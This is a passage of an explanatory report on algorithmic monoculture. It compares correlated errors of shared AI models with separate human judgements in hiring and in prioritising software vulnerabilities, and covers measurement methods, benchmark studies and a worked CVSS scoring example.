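Peng and Garg simulated 2,000 students competing for 1,000 college places. When the errors followed an exponential distribution, which falls between these two types, adding colleges made little difference to who got in.

This result depends on using the highest score, which decides the outcome in a market where a student needs only one offer. Averaging many scores would still identify the stronger student, as long as the errors have a finite average. An organisation that keeps several independent judgements therefore has to decide how to combine them, and has to know how likely very large errors are.

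### Why sharing may cost less than these models suggest

Hedden and Raghavan reply first that separate evaluators don't make independent errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data and use the same CVs and LinkedIn profiles. The more errors the evaluators share, the less is lost by replacing them with one model. In the flaw-ranking example, this overlap in errors raised the break-even rate from 0.55% to 1.7%.

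Their second reply is about incentives. A firm whose competitors all rely on one algorithm can profit by finding good candidates whom that algorithm overlooks, so it has a reason to look for independent information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how much value can be lost when firms choose freely in this way. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The paper compares the best total value the firms could achieve with the worst total at which no firm would gain if it alone switched rankings. The ratio of the best to the worst is called the *price of anarchy*, and in their hiring model it is at most 2, for any number of firms and rankings.

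The proof tracks what happens to the candidates whom the firms would hire in the best arrangement when each firm instead chooses for itself. If other firms have already hired enough of these candidates to account for half the total value, the group already has that half. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could collect it by switching to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

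The worst case arises when firms choose between two shared rankings. One always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. The other reliably places two excellent candidates near the top, but in no fixed order. Each firm does best by using the first ranking, but together they hire only one excellent candidate when they could have hired both. Because both rankings are shared, the loss comes from choosing the wrong one, and it doesn't show that separate evaluators would have done twice as well.

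The limit of 2 holds when each firm makes one hire, no hire has a negative value, and every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If biased advice can make the right order only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that with no restriction on the advice, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

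The third reply is that firms can share an *ensemble*, which combines the outputs of several models or methods into one decision. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulation. They drew true values for 1,000 candidates from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared firms that all used a single estimate of each candidate, firms that each had an independent estimate, and firms that all used the average of those independent estimates. Over 1,000 runs, the average produced the best hires, independent estimates did nearly as well, and the single shared estimate did worst. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all made offers at once.

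That order is largely due to how much information each version uses. With ten firms, the ensemble averages ten independent estimates, which reduces the error's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.16. The ordinary shared model uses only one estimate, which is no more accurate than any single firm's. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the choice most buyers face, between a more accurate shared model and less accurate separate judgements. It also gives the evaluators independent errors, which the first reply calls implausible. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that such an ensemble is practical, since asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

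### Giving up on a good option too early

Hedden and Raghavan think another objection to sharing may be the most compelling. People who always choose what looks best so far may never find out that something else is better. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing her to anyone.

Hedden and Raghavan model this as a repeated choice between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far and sees only how that option turns out. If the better option has an unlucky start, people drop it and learn nothing more about it. Everyone in a monoculture works from the same record, while a polyculture has several groups that each keep their own. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely than a polyculture to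 leave an observer who can see all the records at the end unable to tell which option was better.

Suppose a group with a given starting record has a 20% chance of getting stuck on the worse option. Three separate groups will all get stuck only 0.8% of the time. If only one of them settles on the better option, the combined records still contain plenty of evidence about both options.

Hiring limits the damage from shared errors, because two firms can't employ the same person at once and most have to try somebody further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Separate evaluators still made better hires than an ordinary shared model, and an observer could learn more from those hires. An ensemble made much better hires than either, and the observer could learn about as much as with separate evaluators. The simulation assumes that every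 firm sees how every other firm's employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic.

In practice, a shared system can try options other than the one that currently looks best. Google and Netflix deliberately show some results they are unsure about, and a few users who ignore the recommendations can generate enough information for everyone else.

### From hiring to security

Hedden and Raghavan extend their defence of sharing to lending and college admissions, where the numbers of loans and places are also roughly fixed. With film awards, every jury can honour the same actor, but Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to discourage this because viewers would soon watch only the first ceremony. Drug companies have a similar reason not to pursue the same compound when only one of them can patent it. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

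Sharing a model can't leave more people jobless when the number of jobs is fixed, but this defence doesn't apply to security, where the number of failures isn't fixed. Any number of the thousand organisations, from none to all, can misjudge a flaw, and one organisation's mistake doesn't prevent another from making it. A similar limit does exist within a single organisation, because a team that can fix 100 of 1,000 flaws this month will leave 900 open however it ranks them. But if every team uses the same ranking, they all leave the same 900 open.

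The reply that people's errors are correlated applies fully here too. It is the best reason not to require an error rate of 0.55%, although the 1.7% figure is based on an invented pattern of human mistakes.

The reply about incentives applies here only if organisations bear the harm of failing together. Suppose a shared model errs on 2% of reports and analysts err on 5%. An organisation that counts only its own direct loss, 1 unit per failure, will adopt the model. If all thousand do the same, the expected harm is 182 units per report, compared with 158 for analysts who share some errors and 50 for independent ones. With a model that errs on just under 5% of reports, the harm is about nine times that of independent analysts, so the limit of 2 doesn't hold here. That limit applies to the value of hires, and the hiring model includes nothing like a surge that makes everyone's repairs more expensive.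 If the best possible outcome were a thousand safe organisations, even a guarantee of half that outcome would allow 500 to be unsafe.

Suppose instead that the victims bear the losses from the overload themselves. When all thousand fail together, each loses 9.1 units on average. An organisation that uses the 2% model along with everybody else can expect to lose 0.18 units per report. If it keeps an analyst whose errors are unrelated to the model's, it can expect to lose about 0.06, even though the analyst makes more mistakes. This gives it a strong reason to stay independent, but only if it knows how many others use the model. Toups complains that nobody outside the vendors knows where commercial systems are in use, which suggests that organisations often won't know how many others share their model.

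An ensemble can reduce the error rate, but if every organisation follows the same one, they all still fail together when it is wrong. It therefore has to meet the same break-even error rate as any other shared model. Suppose the ensemble takes a majority vote among three sources that each err on 5% of reports. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 0.7% of reports, which is below the 1.7% break-even rate for a comparison with analysts who share some errors. If each source has a 40% chance of misjudging the confusing flaws, as the analysts did, the vote is wrong on about 1.8% of reports, slightly above the break-even rate.

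Peng and Garg's result about many evaluators carries over only where organisations pass on warnings. A good candidate needs only one enthusiastic firm to get a job, but a security team that finds a flaw protects only its own organisation unless others hear about it and act. If they do, any one of a thousand teams could alert the rest by noticing the guest account. Any of them could also raise a false alarm, and if wild overestimates are common, a warning from a single team will be weak evidence of a real flaw.

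The objection about giving up too early may be stronger in security than in hiring. Suppose teams have two methods for judging flaws, and the better one misses two serious flaws in its first month. Teams that share one record may all drop it for good. In hiring, a firm has to try another candidate when its first choice is taken, but nothing similar forces some security teams to keep trying the better method. Separate records would also help less than they do in Hedden and Raghavan's model, because a team that fixes a flaw rarely finds out whether anyone would have attacked it.

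## Measuring how far errors are shared

To compare a shared model with separate decision-makers, an organisation needs to know how often each of them errs and how often they err on the same cases. Everyday work rarely shows either, so the organisation has to run a test.

### Setting up the test

The test needs cases with trustworthy answers that don't come from the decision-makers under test. For software flaws, these could be reports from two years ago, because it is now clearer which flaws attackers used. But a model's training data may include the outcomes of old cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that three models were all extremely confident and correct on 27% of the forecasting questions, and interprets this as a sign that answers had leaked into the training data. Recent cases that experts have investigated thoroughly reduce this problem, but they cost more.

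Using another model to mark the answers is cheaper, but the marking model misses the errors it shares with the model being tested, which are the ones the test should count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

Answer keys can also be wrong or too strict, so someone should check the key when every decision-maker disagrees with it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 difficult science questions, and all four gave the same answer, marked wrong, on six. On inspection, only four of the six were real shared errors. In one of those four, the models all set up a problem about an accelerating object in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, when the answer was 3,536.

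Each decision-maker then works through the same cases separately, with the instructions and evidence it would have in real use. Analysts shouldn't see the model's answers or each other's. A language model should answer each case several times, since a mistake in a single run could be one the model always makes or one it makes occasionally. The organisation records which cases each decision-maker got wrong and what wrong answers it gave. Total error rates aren't enough, because two models that each err on 10% of cases may make all the same mistakes or have none in common.

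Finally, the organisation compares the joint errors with the independence baseline, separately for each level of severity. Two teams that overrate a harmless flaw waste an evening, but if they underrate a flaw that attackers can use, both networks stay open to attack. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports how often all three medical models in a group gave the same wrong answer and how often the group made a high-risk error. When the models could consult reference texts in the standard way, the group of leading models gave the same wrong answer nearly 40% more often than the average group.

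### Three measures from one table

Suppose a company tests models A and B on 200 old flaw reports. Each report has four possible answers: fix the flaw today, this week, this month or never. Before the test, an expert marked 40 of the reports as having a misleading first page.

| Reports | Number | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading first page | 40 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 6.4 |
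| Straightforward | 160 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All, ignoring the difference | 200 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 2 |

The two models err together on 12 reports, or 6%. If their errors were independent, they would err together on two, or 1%. The error correlation ρ is therefore (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

**Agreement when both are wrong** is the share of joint errors on which two decision-makers give the same wrong answer. If A and B give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12 reports they both get wrong, it is 75%, compared with a third if they chose wrong answers at random. The measure is useful because two different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement. It doesn't show how often both err, so a pair that errs together once in a thousand cases could score 100%.

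The **all-fail rate** is the share of cases on which every decision-maker errs. Suppose a third model also errs on 10% of reports, and all three err on seven of the 200. The all-fail rate is then 3.5%, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. Adding decision-makers can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, so a rate for three models isn't comparable with a rate for thirty.

ρ can be misleading when error rates differ. If one model errs on 2% of cases and another on 20%, ρ can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger one. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) makes the same point about Cohen's kappa, a related measure of agreement beyond chance: it corrects for accuracy, but accuracy still limits the values it can take. A buyer should therefore ask for the counts behind the correlation.

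A buyer also can't work out the all-fail rate from ρ. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on a mixed set of 480 questions, and all 15 failed on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average ρ predicted far fewer joint failures. On a harder set of 200 questions, all 15 failed on six. With so few joint failures, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%.

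### Why the baseline matters

In the worked example, the models err together on ten more reports than the simple baseline predicts, partly because reports with a misleading first page are harder. Each model errs on 40% of those reports, so even independent errors would coincide on 16% of them, or 6.4 reports. Adding the straightforward reports brings the expected number of joint errors to 6.5, compared with 2 under the simple baseline. Difficulty therefore explains 4.5 of the ten extra joint errors, leaving 5.5 unexplained.

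Jo and colleagues applied this reasoning to two large sets of published test results. One, from a Stanford project called HELM, covers 72 language models and 14,042 questions. The other, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker, to calculate how likely each model was to answer each question correctly. They then checked whether the models' errors were still correlated after accounting for these probabilities.

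When the analysis treated all questions as equally difficult, the remaining errors were strongly correlated, in line with earlier studies. After it allowed for differences in difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Question difficulty could therefore explain most of the apparent monoculture.

However, the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would also make a question look hard. To test how much this mattered, Jo and colleagues started with only OpenAI's models, which probably have much of their design and training in common. After adjusting for difficulty, these models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated. As the researchers added other companies' models, more correlation appeared among OpenAI's, because some of the "hard" questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. The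 same thing happened with 40 simple programs of one type that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Shared errors are thus hardest to detect when all the available models have them. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of joint errors, leaving no correlation to detect.

They leave the HELM results undecided but conclude that some monoculture is real in the Hugging Face data, because the models formed two clusters that matched developer more closely than accuracy or subject. They advise analysts to choose a baseline on theoretical grounds, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines and investigate any differences.

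The right baseline depends on what the buyer is deciding. To estimate harm, a buyer needs the raw count of joint errors, because a network is left just as exposed whether a confusing report or similar training caused the mistake. To compare a shared model with the current analysts, the buyer can give both the same cases. Adjusting for the difficulty of cases is most useful when deciding whether to buy a second model. If a report lacks an essential fact, another model will probably fail on it too, and the money would be better spent on getting the fact. If an expert marks the difficult cases in advance, as in the worked example, the buyer doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes.

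### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides the broadest evidence, covering models released up to 2024. The 60% agreement mentioned earlier comes from 71 models on the HELM questions. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have ten options, 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. The higher agreement among accurate models remained after the researchers accounted for whether models came from the same company. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no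 publicly stated link between them.

These comparisons assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but people who write multiple-choice tests often make one wrong option especially tempting. Two students who have never met can easily both choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models rarely all failed on the same question.

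In a more practical test, the 2025 study had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. It then simulated 20 firms offering the same job, each of which chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuited to the job.

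Newer models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average ρ of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. ρ was 0.07 between leading models and less accurate ones that anyone can download. This may be low partly because the difference in accuracy limits how high ρ can go.

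*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. The two leading commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were equally accurate. Of the 43 passages that at least one of them got wrong, both got 27 wrong, so each made 35 errors. Independent errors would have coincided on two or three passages, and the counts imply a ρ of about 0.75. Pairing the two therefore gives a buyer little protection against errors, although at least one of the 44 models was right on all but two passages. The study doesn't establish whether the overlap comes from training, from the models' behaviour or from ambiguous passages.

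Forecasts need a different measure because they are probabilities, not simply right or wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of three companies' models, and these stayed about the same when it left out questions whose answers had probably leaked. But the correlations are still inflated because each model's error is measured against the same outcome. If half the questions turned out "yes", even unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points would have an error correlation of 0.8. The three models forecast better than that, and all of them tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", so some of the correlation is probably real. Calculating it separately for questions that turned out "yes" and "no" would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

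A few extreme cases can also inflate a correlation between numerical errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83 on the usual measure, but 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

Several studies convert correlations into an effective number of independent decisions. By that measure, the ten copies of one model tested by Begin and colleagues counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters drawn from different models would count as about 2.2. Each trial used only 50 questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found about 2.2 for nine models that judged how pairs of statements were related. All nine models were wrong on the same 5.1% of pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be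 expected in the whole test if their errors were independent. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which found similar clusters of errors, warns that variation in difficulty can also produce such clusters.

Results are more reassuring for a person who needs only one model to decide in their favour. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's decisions. These findings are less reassuring for a company that relies on two models, since it gets no benefit from the other 48.

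### Predicting joint failure without an answer key

Trustworthy answers are expensive to obtain, so a way to find dissimilar models without them would be useful. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict joint failures from how models write. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the responses to measure how much they differed between each pair of models.

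Compression software saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two responses have many patterns in common, they take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after scrambling the characters in each response, then subtracted the predicted value from the original result. The difference depends on how a model orders its text, not just on which characters it uses most.

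They then tested the same models five times on each of ten separate sets of questions. For every pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They compared this with a baseline calculated from the pair's own error rates and an estimate, based on the other 36 models, of how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen. The baseline accounts for multiple-choice options that are especially likely to mislead models, but only partly for differences in difficulty between questions.

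Pairs whose writing differed more failed together less often. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and joint failure was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly different from zero on only four. Agreement beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted joint failure.

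A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after those allowances. The method could help a buyer choose which models to test, but it can't replace testing them. It also doesn't show that making models write differently would make them fail on different cases. Tieman and Markou tested models without the tools and company data they would have in a real deployment.

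### Four million job applications

Evidence from real deployments is rare because vendors seldom release their records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics declined to recommend about 42% of the applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because an employer with thousands of applicants is unlikely to reconsider those who were not recommended.

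Most of the employers used different models. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. Only 42 models were used by more than one company. But the models relied largely on the same games, and pymetrics reused each person's results for any application in the next 330 days. One bad performance could therefore affect every application a person made in that period, so noise in a single test could become an error shared across employers.

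For a baseline, the researchers replaced each person with a different, randomly chosen applicant at every position the person had applied to, and calculated how often all the replacements would be rejected. Real applicants were rejected everywhere more often than this, however many positions they applied to. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from Pymetrics, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and one person in 6,000. This comparison is rougher than the researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The result for four applications covers 35,712 people and is much more reliable.

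People who fail everywhere they apply might have succeeded with other jobs. To find out, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a human recruiter. Since nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers then considered only positions that shared other applicants with the jobs the person had actually applied for. An applicant would have to apply to 25 of these to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would be enough if the decisions were independent. As 0.1% of 939 is less than one person, the figure of 25 depends on very few applicants.

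The study also shows that pooled results can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, which is above the 80% threshold below which US guidelines call for a closer look. But when positions were examined separately, about 11% of those with enough data fell below the threshold for black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Around 26% of black applicants' applications went to these positions.

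These results don't show how many of the joint rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Someone who was rejected ten times may have been unsuited to all ten jobs, and ten careful recruiters working separately might have rejected them too. The baseline doesn't account for differences between applicants, just as a simple baseline for test questions doesn't account for differences in difficulty.

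For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce, and the difference was not statistically significant across all the numbers of applications per applicant. Among 124 invented applicants with ten applications each, four (3.2%) heard back from nobody, compared with an expected eight (6.4%).

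This is weaker evidence for independent human judgement than it seems. Kline and colleagues deliberately made the applications equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for employers to agree on. The employers' decisions could therefore look independent even if they would have rejected many of the same real people. The exact same CV rarely went to two companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat CVs with the same name, race, gender and a few other details as one applicant. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers, not screening results. Some of the companies probably used screening software too, so the comparison isn't purely with human judgement. A fairer test would have separate recruiters and the shared system judge the same real applicants.

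### How independent human errors are

The little direct evidence on human errors doesn't support treating people as independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier work that puts the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At these values, a very large crowd is equivalent to only about three to ten independent forecasters. The study contrasts this range with the 0.77 it found for language models, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier work used similar questions and measured errors the same way.

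People also agree beyond chance on unfamiliar tasks. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), online participants predicted how parts of an image-recognition system would respond to pictures. Cohen's kappa between pairs of participants reached 0.40. Kappa counts agreement on correct answers as well as mistakes, so it is an indirect sign of shared errors.

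Some of the models' shared errors may have come from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared average forecasting errors across five subject areas and found that, before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters already erred in much the same directions as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five subject areas this could be chance. If the pattern is real, replacing a model with people who hold the same assumptions would remove less of the shared error than a buyer might hope.

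How strongly people's errors correlate probably varies a great deal with the work, since analysts who see different evidence have more reason to differ than analysts who read the same report. Testing an organisation's own staff is therefore better than relying on general figures. If ten analysts judge the same 200 reports separately, the organisation can see whether their mistakes are scattered or concentrated on a few confusing flaws. This pattern affects how accurate a shared model must be to justify replacing the analysts.

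### What a blind sample can establish

Once a model is in use, an organisation can check it by reviewing a random sample of its decisions. The reviewer should reach an answer before seeing the model's, because people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 decisions would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. An organisation that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a review finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions checked. If the reviewer finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

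The calculation requires 300 separate cases. Suppose the sample covers 30 flaw reports, each judged in ten deployments of the same model. If the deployments always give the same answer, the reviewer has checked only 30 separate decisions, so the limit is about 9.5%. Organisations that pool their reviews of a shared model can easily count repeated answers as separate cases, because their combined sample looks much larger than it is.

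A sample with no errors is also weak evidence about rare kinds of cases. If 4% of reports are confusing, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. Getting all 12 right is compatible with an error rate of up to 22% on confusing reports, which are the most likely source of shared errors. To show that this rate is below 1%, the reviewer would need to deliberately collect about 300 confusing reports. A random sample of ordinary reports cannot set a limit on the error rate for reports that an attacker has chosen or written to mislead the model.

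Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer notices only half of the model's errors, finding none in 300 decisions puts the true error rate at no more than about 2%. A reviewer who relies on the same misleading first page as the model may miss every error of that kind, however large the sample. For some cases, the reviewer therefore needs better evidence than the model had, such as a working copy of the program to try the attack on. The result applies only to the model version tested, so the organisation has to sample again when the vendor updates the model.

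## Deciding which software flaws to fix first

Security teams usually know of more flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank them and work down the list. A flaw rated low stays on the list but can go unfixed for weeks. Researchers have tested people and AI models on this task using real flaws, and both often make mistakes. A team that wants to give the job to a model therefore needs to know whether the model tends to rate flaws too high or too low, and how many other teams will make the same mistakes.

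### From a report to a repair queue

When someone reports a new flaw, one of several hundred authorised organisations gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and publishes a description, often only two or three sentences long. That organisation or another one rates how serious the flaw is. Each security team then checks which of its machines run the affected software, combines the public rating with what it knows about those machines, and sets a date for the repair. Teams commonly use four aids to decide which flaws to fix first, and each measures something different.

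The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that would do. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical. FIRST, the body that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity and not risk, since attackers may never exploit a severe flaw.

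The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), also from FIRST, uses a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days, and updates the estimates daily. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that attackers use only 2% to 7% of flaws, so the estimates could save a team a lot of work. But EPSS doesn't account for how much harm an attack would do to a particular organisation.

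CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes too late to protect the first victims.

*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC), which CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of a score. Analysts judge whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the attack would harm the organisation's work and people's wellbeing. These judgements lead to one of four instructions: Track (fix on the usual schedule), Track* (the same, but watch more closely), Attend (fix sooner than usual) or Act (fix as soon as possible).

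Teams that use different prioritization systems will often fix the same flaws in a different order. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's regular security releases. The results differed greatly, even on which flaws belonged at the top. Some difference is natural, since severity and likelihood are different things. However, EPSS uses CVSS components among its inputs, so a mistake in a public CVSS score can affect both.

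### The public score that teams already share

Many organisations' decisions were linked by a shared source of data long before they used AI. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, has been the usual source of CVSS scores for decades. Government rules and the payment-card industry's security standard both rely on its data. If the NVD lists a flaw at 6.5 when it should be 7.5, every company that fixes only flaws scored 7.0 or higher within a week will leave it for later.

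The NVD is now one of many sources of CVSS scores. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 458 organisations in 40 countries with authority to issue CVE identifiers by mid-2025. These organisations can publish their own CVSS score with each entry, and the NVD may add a different one. NVD analysts acknowledged in interviews that if they mark an entry as analysed without adding a score, readers may take this as agreement with the score already there.

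The NVD can't examine every flaw closely, partly because of its workload. It published 40,009 flaws in 2024, over 38% more than in 2023, according to *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). By mid-2024, its team of 21 had analysed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 flaws received since February. AI tools that search for flaws add to the workload, though these counts don't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

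Scores from different sources often conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked at flaws that both the NVD and another authority had scored by January 2025, and found that 73% of the authorities typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight CVSS components. The share on a looser count fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% between February 2025 and March 2026. Longer descriptions may have contributed to the drop, but the looser count treats every score that the NVD left alone as agreement, so the share would also fall if the NVD were scoring fewer flaws itself.

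Matching scores aren't always independent. Disagreement was much more likely when the outside authority published first than when the NVD did, which may mean that authorities often follow the NVD's score once they have seen it. Conflicting scores can both be right. For example, one version of Linux may enable a protection by default that makes a flaw harder to exploit, while another leaves it off. A single shared score will then be wrong for some users, even if it was calculated carefully.

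### One misread component

Return to the file-transfer program with the guest account, and suppose that the flaw lets an attacker read confidential files but not change or delete them. A CVSS 3.1 score starts with eight judgements, most of which have a numerical weight:

| Component | Correct reading | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Over a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
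| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged (the damage stays under the same security authority) | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | High impact | 0.56 |
| Integrity | No impact | 0 |
| Availability | No impact | 0 |

The first four weights give the exploitability part of the score, and confidentiality gives the impact part:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

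impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The total is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, or High. Now suppose the scorer misses the guest account and decides that an attacker needs an ordinary login. Privileges required changes from "none" to "low", and its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability drops to about 2.84, the total to 6.43, and the rounded score to 6.5, or Medium.

Suppose a company fixes High flaws within 7 days and Medium ones during maintenance on day 30. If its analyst mistakenly rates a High flaw as Medium, the company stays exposed for 23 extra days. If one analyst in twenty makes this mistake, 50 of a thousand such companies are still exposed after the first week, and an attacker scanning the internet for the program will find that only one target in twenty is vulnerable.

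If all thousand companies use one model and it makes the mistake, all of them are still vulnerable after the first week. The attacker has 20 times as many targets and more than three weeks to prepare and carry out an attack. An attacker with access to the same model could check in advance how it rates the flaw and learn that most companies are likely to wait. If the attack succeeds, the victims will all need help at once, causing the overload problems described earlier. A listing in CISA's catalogue could still move the flaw to the top of every queue, but only after somebody had noticed an attack.

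If the model makes such a mistake one time in twenty, the average is still 50 exposed companies per report, as in the earlier examples, but each mistake exposes all thousand companies to the attacker at once.

### How consistently people score flaws

People often disagree about how severe a flaw is, and the same person's rating can change over time. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. Their answers were inconsistent on attack vector, user interaction and scope. Nine months later, 59 of them volunteered to score the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 people gave different severity ratings.

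The 68% is the share of people who changed at least one rating. The researchers planned the main survey around four flaws per person. If the changes were unrelated, a 25% chance of changing each rating would be enough to produce that figure. That is still a lot of noise, since many of these changes could move a repair date. A model that always gives the same answer to the same report would remove this noise, but it would also repeat its mistakes.

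The study doesn't show that people's errors are independent. Wunder and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on features of CVSS, such as troublesome components, than on the scorer's experience or knowledge of the documentation. If everyone finds the same components confusing, some mistakes will coincide. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation, so they couldn't have learned from it the official way to score a confusing case.

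Participants also reported that about ten people on average help score each flaw. When one of them makes a mistake, another may object. A company that replaces this group with one model loses those objections, although ten people who read the same short description may not disagree much.

The survey doesn't measure how often people would miss the guest account. In a preliminary survey of 18 experienced scorers, one was unsure what privileges an attack required because they didn't know the software. The researchers decided that the required-privileges component depended too much on context, and concentrated on others.

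### Six models and 31,000 flaws

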